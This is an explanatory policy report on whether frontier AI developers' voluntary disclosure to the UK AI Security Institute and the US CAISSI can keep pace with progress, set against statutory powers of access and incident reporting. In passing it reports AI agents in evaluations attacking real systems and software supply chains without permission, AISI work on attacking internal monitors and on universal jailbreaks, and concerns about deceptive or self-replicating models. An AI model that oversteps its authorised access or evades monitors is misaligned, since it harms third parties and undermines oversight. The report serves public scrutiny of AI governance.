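# Voluntary disclosure by frontier AI developers to governments, and whether it can keep pace with AI progress

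## What a government institute can ask AI developers to share

Governments get most of what they know about the most capable AI systems from the companies that build them. Disclosure is voluntary when no law requires a developer to hand over a document, answer a question or let officials test a model. In the United Kingdom the main recipient is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023. In the United States it is a small centre inside the Department of Commerce. Both depend on the goodwill of a few frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of general capability.

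Governments depend on developers for this evidence because the developers hold it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car testing, where the US road-safety agency can crash-test a car and publish the data. Nobody outside the company can do the same to an unreleased model, which exists only on machines that the developer controls. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can question it, but only with its filters on, and its answers won't reveal what the company's internal tests found or what it plans to train next. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes a "large information asymmetry" between developers and the people who oversee or use their systems, and adds that the pace of progress makes it worse. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) notes that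 until recently states had no warning when a company was training a powerful new model, and would first hear of it from the company's blog.

A government institute could learn something about AI capabilities even if no developer cooperated with it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can test those models. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute could therefore use open models to estimate how capable released models were at hacking about half a year ago, but it would know nothing about unreleased ones.

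### AISI and its American counterpart

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Sunak as saying that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The institute's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the companies whose models they test, and it advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits.

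The AI Security Institute (AISI) belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026. On 22 July, the government announced that it would share out the department's functions and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce to drive overall strategy. Jade Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, now advises the taskforce on security and serves as the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but did not give it any legal powers.

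AISI lacks a regulator's usual powers to order a firm to produce documents and fine it for refusing, and it cannot take a product off the market, as regulators sometimes can. In a written answer on 28 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan restated the position that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by whichever regulator covers that use, while AISI builds an evidence base and informs government decisions. Under this approach, a medical regulator looks at AI in medicine and a financial regulator looks at AI in banks, but a model not yet used outside its developer seems to fall to no particular regulator.

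AISI's findings go to developers, who can strengthen their safeguards in response, and to national security bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). This gives companies some reason to cooperate and ministers some reason to care if a company stops, though stopping breaks no rule. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AISI could not order the company to share it, so the matter went to the House of Commons as a question for the prime minister.

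The American body has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *AI Safety Institute* page). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) confirms that it is the same organisation, calling it "recently renamed" and tracing it back to the AI Safety Institute, and ABC News gives CAISI as its name "until recently". The latest name reflects a wider federal decision to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super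 intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and like AISI it works through voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its remit includes unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It is also meant to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which presumably matters to British officials who want more from American companies. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. ABC also reported, citing two former officials, that its staff had recently been asked to report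 informally to a White House office.

### What the British government first asked for

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for the summit, and it wrote the document to help readers judge those policies. The document covers nine areas, including testing, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI-generated material. Officials called it a "potential menu" and wrote that they were "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

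The menu of possible disclosures is demanding. Before a training run, a developer would give the relevant government authority a description of the model, the computing power and data it planned to use, evidence from smaller models that the full run was safe enough, and a prediction of any dangerous capabilities. During training, it would send updates at each evaluation checkpoint, including any unexpected capabilities. At deployment, it would supply the test results, the risks with and without safeguards, and its monitoring plans. It would notify the government when a model crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds, and again before release once the precautions were in place. It would give outside evaluators enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model (to train it further for their tests), and versions without its safeguards.

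The document covers nearly everything that people argue over in 2026. Officials wrote that policies must be "proportionate and based on capabilities", which is an early version of the idea behind later proposals for staged disclosure. The document sets no consequences for a company that takes up none of its options.

### Eight kinds of disclosure

Developers are much more willing to share some things than others. Published model documentation is the easiest to share, because the developer decides what goes in and so risks little. It is usually a model card, a report that accompanies a release and sets out what the model is for, how it did on tests and where it fails. The 2023 document compares model cards to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. Customers, journalists and outside researchers learn the most from them, while an institute that has already tested the model may learn little.

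An institute can also ask for access to a finished model. If it gets access before release, its testers find out what the model can do before the public does. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Outside testers often find faults that the developer's own staff missed, but the developer risks a delayed launch, an unwelcome finding, or a leak of the model itself. To guard against leaks, the British document proposes letting evaluators work through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

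Some tests require a model without its safeguards, the filters and trained refusals that stop it from being used for harm. DualChem, for example, is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with CAISSI and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop reports that the models were right about half the time, that the best was right about two-thirds of the time, and that they mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. When a model refuses, however, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable to answer or its safeguards stopped it. Testing a version without safeguards resolves this, and also shows what capabilities a criminal would gain by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak, a way around the refusals. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide such versions. National security officials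 benefit most from this access, but it requires the developer to let people it does not employ use a more dangerous form of its product.

An institute can ask how a system's safeguards work, which is a separate request from asking for them to be switched off. A commercial system is typically a core model plus smaller models that screen its inputs and outputs. A developer might explain which screening model handles questions about viruses and how high its confidence score must be before it blocks one. Testers can then attack the weak points directly instead of guessing where they are. Anyone else who obtained the explanation could do the same, so developers have good reason to keep it out of public documents and to be selective about which officials see it.

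Governments can use incident reports to learn what has gone wrong. The 2023 document covers any case in which an AI system, "deployed or not", causes or nearly causes substantial harm. It suggests recording the dates, the models involved, the people affected and how the company could have avoided the incident. Nearly everyone outside the company would learn something from such a report, including rival developers whose systems have the same weakness. The developer that reports the incident risks embarrassment, lost customers and lawsuits. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, a letter on the UK Parliament website asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such events and whether they were adequate.

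Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is harder still for outsiders to see because there is no product to test. An informative disclosure would say which unreleased model the company's engineers are using, for what work, and how much of that work a person checks. The subject received a paragraph or two in 2023 but has since become central. AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The prime minister read the passage to MPs on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company that answers questions about internal use reveals that it has an unreleased model and discloses something about how it does research.

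A company's internal measures of progress, such as its scores on its own tests over time and its estimates of how much AI speeds up its researchers, would show how fast AI is advancing. The British document also mentions model families, groups of models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size or the amount of computing used in training. Comparing the models in a family shows an evaluator how performance changes with these factors, which gives a basis for guessing at the next model that a single model can't provide. Governments would learn a great deal from this information, but if it leaked, it would also show competitors which investments pay off.

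Finally, an institute can ask for plans for coming training runs. Belfield lists what a company could disclose in advance: start and end dates, expected computing power, the training data, the capability it expects, the location and size of the computing cluster, its security, and who will test the model and for how long. Much of the value of these figures comes from checking them against each other. If a company says that its cluster sustains 10²⁰ operations a second and that the run will last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run can use at most about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company declares a tenth of that, or ten times as much, the institute should ask why. The institute can also check the capability that the company predicts by using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between computing power, data and a model's performance.

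If an institute knew when a training run would end, it could have its testers ready, and cyber agencies could help guard the cluster. The developer would be giving away hints about its release date and costs, and a description of the data might give copyright holders evidence. Belfield argues that the burden is small because companies already hold all this information. This is convincing about the paperwork, but the larger concern is what a rival could do with the information. On this, he says only that the benefits and drawbacks of sharing must be weighed item by item, and that trusted governments should receive some information that the public should not.

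The ordering is rough. A serious incident may be harder to admit to than a training schedule.

### Who sees it, and who can check it

Companies could disclose most of these items either publicly or to government alone. Public disclosure lets researchers, customers and journalists check a company's account. Confidential disclosure can include more detail, because the company need not worry about competitors and attackers reading it. A company can also split a subject between the two. Belfield gives the example of a company that states publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tells its government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. For dangerous capabilities, the British document similarly suggests publishing summary results but withholding from the public the techniques for drawing those capabilities out.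 It adds that government could share commercially sensitive material with industry in aggregated or anonymous form.

When companies share information confidentially, the public has to rely on the institute to use it well. If the institute stops publishing, as CAISSI has, the information may still improve government decisions, but nobody outside government can judge whether it does.

An institute with access to a model can run its own tests and vouch for the results. When a company gives it information instead, the institute must rely on the company's word and whatever cross-checks it can devise. Access therefore provides stronger evidence where it is available, but only about the model being tested. The institute still depends on the company to disclose what those tests can't reveal, such as a near-miss last month, how engineers used an earlier version, or the size of the next training run.

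### From Bletchley to the change of name

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments including those of the US and China signed a non-binding declaration that encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Sunak announced the institute at the same summit.

At a second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Belfield quotes the two that matter most for disclosure. In the first, the companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training". In the seventh, they promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the rest, unless this would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments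 or appointed body, as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government, so AISI can ask them for this detail only as a trusted actor, which is a vaguer status.

In 2025 both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and the British one became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about its work that year. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

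## The case for trusted relationships without legal powers

British ministers defend AISI's lack of legal powers as a sensible division of labour, in which AISI works with developers before release and regulators enforce the law afterwards. Narayan, the AI minister, made this argument at length to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 (transcript: *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

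Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could stop a company from deploying an AI system if its design carried a serious risk. Narayan named the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions, and said that regulators in most other areas check compliance afterwards. When she objected that medicines need approval before sale and AI doesn't, he answered that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", and that Britain had instead built expertise inside the state to assess models early. He had no single answer on whether existing regimes oblige developers to disclose anything in advance. Scrutiny before release therefore seems to depend almost entirely on AISI's relationships with the companies, and goodwill may not be enough to sustain it.

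The government does legislate on AI when it can identify the harm. Narayan pointed to criminal liability for developers whose models can create child sexual abuse material, and to powers ministers were seeking to close gaps in online safety law around chatbots. He was doubtful about "static forms of regulation" for a technology that keeps changing. The strongest version of this position is that a state should write rules for the harms it understands and, for those it doesn't yet understand, get its own experts as close to the technology as it can.

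### Why a company might tell a partner more

The argument is that companies can share more with officials who have no power to punish them. A company questioned by an enforcer has to assume that its answer could become evidence against it. Lawyers will check the reply, which will probably cover only what the official asked. That is a serious limitation when the official is outside the company and doesn't know what to ask about. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot fine anyone, so a developer's engineers can show AISI staff an unfinished safeguard, or a test result they don't understand themselves, without starting a legal process. AISI calls itself "a startup in government", which fits the idea of technical people on both sides talking as colleagues.

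Some of the AI Security Institute's published work depended on access that an inspector might have struggled to get. In July 2026, its staff reported on attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which watch for misbehaviour by AI inside the company. Customers never use these monitors, so a law about products would probably not have covered them. In November 2025, staff described testing a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the intentions of the people in charge of it. These examples show that companies will open internal systems to a body without legal powers, but they don't show whether the same companies would have shared less with a body that had them.

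### What the company gets in return

AISI's testers attack a system's safeguards and tell the developer which ones failed. In February 2026 they published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. A developer would much rather learn about such a technique from AISI than from a criminal.

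Governments can give developers some help that is hard to buy. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2024 that state-backed evaluators can bring national security information and expertise into their tests. A company can hire virologists, but it normally can't find out what intelligence agencies know about the groups trying to build a weapon, so it has to guess which answers would help those groups most. A tester who has seen the intelligence can choose better questions, even if they can't tell the company why they included a particular one.

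Testing by a government body also gives a developer credibility that it can't get by testing itself. In a statement that AJ Bell carried in September 2026, the government said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. That is good publicity for OpenAI.

### Keeping up with the technology

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post of 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that rapid progress in recent months had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". A law passed three years ago might well have tied developers' duties to the release of a product, in which case Parliament would now have to amend it. Under a voluntary arrangement, AISI can ask developers for something different without new legislation.

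Test methods go out of date even faster. In the summer of 2026, AISI staff showed that capping the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes how capable it looks, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. If a statute had fixed the cap, official figures would have understated what the agents could do until legislators changed the law. This argument is weaker against a law that gives officials a general power to ask for information and lets them decide the details, because such a law would not need amending each time a test went out of date.

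### From working practice to formal standard

In the October post, officials drew on three years of testing to name the technical practices and controls they thought most urgent, and explained how they hoped to work on them with developers and others. This work would produce "best practice that could later inform formal technical standards". The officials stated that "AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

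In a young field, it makes sense to let testers and developers try things before anyone writes a formal standard. A standard sets out what an organisation must do to claim that it complies, so if a committee writes one before anybody knows what works, its mistakes become requirements. Governments have already done some of this work together. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice in July. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes a case for having the institutes turn guidance into standards, because they have technical staff, a mandate to work internationally and the standing to bring companies together.

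Someone still has to check that developers meet a standard. RAND outlines four ways of getting developers to meet security standards, and three of them include someone to check compliance: a government regulator, a federal programme that authorises developers to supply the US government, or an industry consortium that certifies its members. The fourth is self-regulation, in which the government helps to develop the standards and shares intelligence and technical expertise. The British approach is closest to self-regulation. If AISI and the developers agree on good practice, nobody will be responsible for checking that developers follow it.

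In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave on the day of the AISI post, Narayan (2026) cited a precedent from 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". It then created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. This is a good argument for funding AISI but a weaker one for leaving it without powers, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave those inspectors the right to enter a mill and question people under oath.

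Narayan did say in the speech that "we will legislate wherever necessary". In February he had told the committee that AI was a significant advance but at heart "an algorithmic method that is not novel". By October he was speaking of "the age of super intelligence", though AISI's powers had not changed.

### "Appropriate transparency"

Three weeks before the AISI post, Andy Burnham used his first address to the UN General Assembly as prime minister to promise that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (*PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). AISI's post summarises the commitment as work towards principles and standards that ensure secure development of the most capable systems, with "appropriate transparency". The phrase leaves open who decides what is appropriate. Under the 2024 Seoul commitments, which also used the word "appropriate", each company decided for itself.

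Burnham may have meant something firmer. According to B.T.'s Danish report of the speech, *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), he promised global principles and standards to secure the transparency and access that "we" need to strengthen our preparedness. Access demands more of a company than transparency does, because the company must let somebody else look rather than just publish a document of its own choosing.

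Burnham also insisted that fundamental decisions on AI "must be taken by elected governments" (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). That is hard to reconcile with letting companies choose what an elected government finds out. He proposed a diplomatic solution, offering Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). President Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology, so Britain may struggle to get American agreement.

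By 30 November the proposed plan had a name, the Manchester Compact, and some content. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Incident reporting would be a real addition to what developers now promise if they reported promptly to governments. EconoTimes also reports that the government was planning legislation, which suggests that ministers do not expect agreements alone to be enough.

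### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 to mark the launch of the Dumfries House Principles on AI. He had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs policy conferences, then facilitated confidential discussions on a text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment and for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

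The principles appear to promise very little on disclosure. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, quotes a commitment to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". This promise is about the models, so a developer could build a chatbot that always tells users it is an AI and still tell the government nothing about its next model. Ditchley's announcement mentions no duty to report incidents, share plans or give officials access, and it describes the aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system". LaCasse adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anybody, and mentions deadlines only for separate commitments that developers have made to the White House.

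A supporter of the voluntary approach could still count the principles as a success. Rival companies agreed on them in under three months, despite what the King called "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", and few parliaments could act that quickly. But it is easier for companies to agree quickly on a text that commits them to little. The principles are stronger evidence that Britain can bring the companies together than that it can persuade them to disclose information.

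### What the position depends on

The arrangement works only while developers choose to cooperate. In September, while the press was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, the government said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company. Both can be true, because a company can continue joint research while withholding a model. But access to the model matters more to an institute that needs to know what the newest systems can do.

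AISI also needs to offer something developers want. A clean report from a government tester should have been especially valuable to Anthropic while it was preparing a share offering that AJ Bell said could be worth $2 trillion, yet the company reportedly withheld the model. One case doesn't prove much, particularly without knowing the company's reasons, but it suggests that credibility may matter less to developers than supporters of this approach suppose.

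Finally, developers have to trust AISI with secrets and with dangerous models. AISI's policy on secrets has been cautious from the start. The trade body techUK (2024) told its members that the institute would not publish detailed results or methods, to stop anyone from manipulating the tests. AISI has had one serious failure in handling models. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against live systems.

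AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of the work. This account includes no leak of a company's information, and other testers had similar incidents around the same time. AISI also reported its own failure publicly, as it would like developers to do. But a developer deciding whether to lend AISI a model without safeguards now has a reason to hesitate that it did not have in the spring.

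### Closeness and dependence

Critics of close relationships worry that an institute that depends on companies for access will be reluctant to annoy them. Its staff might soften a finding, delay it until after a launch, or stop asking for things they expect a company to refuse. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since a softened report looks much like a report on a model with mild problems. This could happen without anyone being corrupt, and the risk is probably greater when many of the testers used to work for the companies.

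AISI's publications are the best evidence that it will report findings that embarrass the companies whose cooperation it needs. On 28 September 2026, in the same month that the government was advertising the pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an unsanctioned attack of this kind during AISI's own incident. A timid institute would have withheld both findings. However, these publications can't show whether AISI chose not to publish other findings or not to ask some questions.

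AISI also does not rely on a single company. It has voluntary collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic, a research agreement with Google DeepMind that it expanded in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft that began in May 2026. If one developer withdrew, AISI would still have access to many frontier models, but it would lose access to that developer's. Tests of other companies' models would not fill the gap, since a test of GPT-6 Astra is a poor guide to what an unreleased Anthropic model can do.

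Narayan gave a broader answer on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks, and asked how Britain could reduce its reliance. Narayan described a "ladder of strategic leverage". He said Britain should first secure enough of what it cannot make, citing a deal for 100,000 AI processors. It should then diversify its suppliers and, in selected fields, build its own technology.

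Most of his examples were about chips, and they don't transfer well to models. If Nvidia won't sell to Britain, the government can go to Groq or Cerebras, but only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Anthropic model. The top of the ladder is more relevant to AISI. Narayan listed "trust and safety" among the fields where Britain should build its own strength, and Byrne said part of the strategy was to "become indispensable". If AISI's testers are good enough, a developer that shuts them out will lose something it cannot easily replace, and AISI will depend on the companies a little less.

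## The case for legal powers to require disclosure

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee told the government that goodwill was not enough. Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which questioned Narayan in July under a shorter name. Seven of its eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and five of them concern information. The government has no statutory power to get access to models, and nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims. Developers don't have to report incidents or supply evidence of safety before a release, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The other gaps include liability and the power to halt a deployment.

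The MPs argued from economics as well as safety. They cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity over the next decade, and said the country would not get the full benefit unless people trusted AI enough to use it. That is plausible, but the estimates don't measure how much of that growth distrust would prevent.

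### What goodwill cannot guarantee

The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and accepted that voluntary cooperation had made it possible. But it complained that a company could still withhold a new model until launch, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when official testers and its own staff disagreed about a model's safety.

A company has little reason to refuse a test it expects to pass, but more reason when an early result worries it or a bad finding could upset investors. Refusals may therefore be rare and still fall on the models that officials most need to see. If so, supporters of the voluntary approach can't take much reassurance from the fact that most tests go ahead without trouble, because it is weak evidence of how companies will act when those models are involved. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute could not test some developers' models before release,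 and that MPs wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

Disagreements are even harder to resolve through voluntary cooperation. Suppose a developer's tests place a model just below the level at which its safety framework requires stronger precautions, and AISI's tests place it just above. AISI can explain its result to the company and brief ministers, but it can't force the developer to delay the launch or hand over test records that might show who is right. The company decides whether the model needs stronger precautions, even though it has a financial interest in concluding that it doesn't.

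The MPs also objected in principle. They wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A government can't make those decisions sensibly if companies choose which facts it receives. This argument would hold even if every developer had been completely open with AISI so far, because voters can't remove a chief executive who accepts too much risk, as they can a minister.

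### Access and evidence before release

A statutory power of access would let officials require a developer to provide a model for testing, with a penalty for refusing. Parliament would have to decide which models it covered, how long before release the developer had to provide them, and whether testers could insist on a version without safeguards.

Britain already has a similar power over social media and search companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from these companies, including foreign ones with British users, and fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. A power over AI models would be more intrusive, since a stolen model is more dangerous than most stolen documents. It would need strict rules on how officials handle what they receive. Developers would have good reason to ask for such rules, because AISI lost control of agents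 in its own cyber tests.

Access lets officials run new tests. Independent verification, which the committee lists separately, means checking what a developer already claims. If a company reports that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, a verifier needs to know which requests the company tried, how it chose them and who graded the answers. The MPs think Britain could export this work, which the industry calls AI assurance. If the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the verifier may be lenient to keep the client. A statute could address this by having the regulator approve or assign verifiers.

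A legal duty to provide safety evidence before release, as the committee has called for, would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show why it believes the model is safe enough to release. At present AISI has to find a problem, often in a short time and with whatever access it has negotiated.

Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to write safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has identified and controlled the major hazards, and it needs the regulator's acceptance. The operator chooses which evidence to offer, so the case can change as the engineering does. An AI safety case would rest on weaker evidence, because engineers understand how gas explodes much better than anyone understands what a new model will do in unfamiliar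 circumstances. Advocates can answer that a developer who can't make the case shouldn't release the model, but that rule would amount to licensing, which goes well beyond a duty to disclose.

### Reporting incidents

In September the committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions they might face, including whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents. It gives as examples models that behave deceptively, get round safeguards or replicate without authorisation, and signs that human control might be failing.

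Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, had already asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether ministers were considering statutory requirements.

Voluntary incident reporting puts the most candid company at a disadvantage. If one developer reports five near-misses and its rival reports none, customers may conclude that the first is more dangerous, when it may only have looked harder for problems. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to report first. A legal duty on all of them to report removes much of this disadvantage. It also makes a lack of reports more informative, because a company that knew of an incident and didn't report it would be breaking the law.

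If the duty applied only to incidents a company knew about, it could lead companies to monitor less, because that would be the easiest way to comply. Parliament would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, and officials would need some way to check that companies met it.

Ministers already accept compulsory reporting for the victims of cyber-attacks. The government promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announcement that accompanied Burnham's appearance before MPs on 30 November. The bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham also wanted AI developers to be "quick to report incidents", but he sought this through international agreement. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital's systems, the hospital would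 have a day to report it, but the measures he announced would not put the same duty on the agent's developer. The hospital could not report an attack that an agent had planned and abandoned, because only the developer would know about it.

### What former employees told MPs

The committee heard three panels on 13 October. According to the witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the first was Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Sunak's chief of staff when AISI was founded. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, appeared last with two senior civil servants.

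Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements while at OpenAI, and that some internal research and forecasts had been kept from publication (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but acknowledged that he had left in late 2024 and that the culture might have changed since.

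Their evidence is fairly old and concerns what OpenAI told the public, so it doesn't show that the company misled AISI. But it does illustrate what an outside body can't easily find out for itself. An official with the legal power to demand documents still has to know that a document exists, and people outside the company may have no way of knowing about an unpublished forecast. A former employee can tell the official what to ask for.

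The committee put this testimony to the companies the same afternoon and asked how they worked with AISI. Byrne said afterwards that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", and that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Byrne favours new rules, so his summary is not neutral. But if the companies do disagree about what they should owe the public, AISI will struggle to get them all to accept the same terms voluntarily.

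British employment law already gives whistleblowers some protection, under rules dating from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. To qualify, a worker must reasonably believe that the information points to something on a statutory list, which includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health or safety. As long as no law requires developers to report incidents, an employee who reveals that a developer hid one can't call this a breach of a legal obligation. The employee has to argue instead that the incident put somebody in danger or fits another item on the list. A legal duty to report incidents would therefore protect whistleblowers better, as well as producing reports from developers themselves.

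Better protection would help most at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. It would help the many engineers in California less, because British employment law generally doesn't cover them.

### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants to keep enforcement away from AISI. It attributed the institute's achievements to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and said the government must protect both. A power to fine developers would endanger that cooperation, and might make it harder for AISI to recruit researchers who want to study models rather than become inspectors.

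The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that supports a law on frontier AI, reached a similar view in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The paper argued that AISI should become an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and that making it a regulator would threaten its trusted status.

*Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials have worried that AISI could lose its early access to American systems even if the regulator were a separate body. The worry is reasonable, because separating the two doesn't settle what happens to AISI's findings. If AISI passes them all to the regulator, developers will treat its testers as inspectors, but if it passes on none, the regulator will have to act without the best evidence in government.

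Aviation offers a possible model. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates the causes of crashes but doesn't apportion blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules. The law also limits what investigators can pass on from witnesses and cockpit recordings. Parliament could likewise protect AISI's routine technical exchanges with developers and require it to tell the regulator about serious hazards. Companies would know the rule in advance, though they would argue about which hazards count as serious, and some would disclose less about borderline cases.

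### The law that Labour promised

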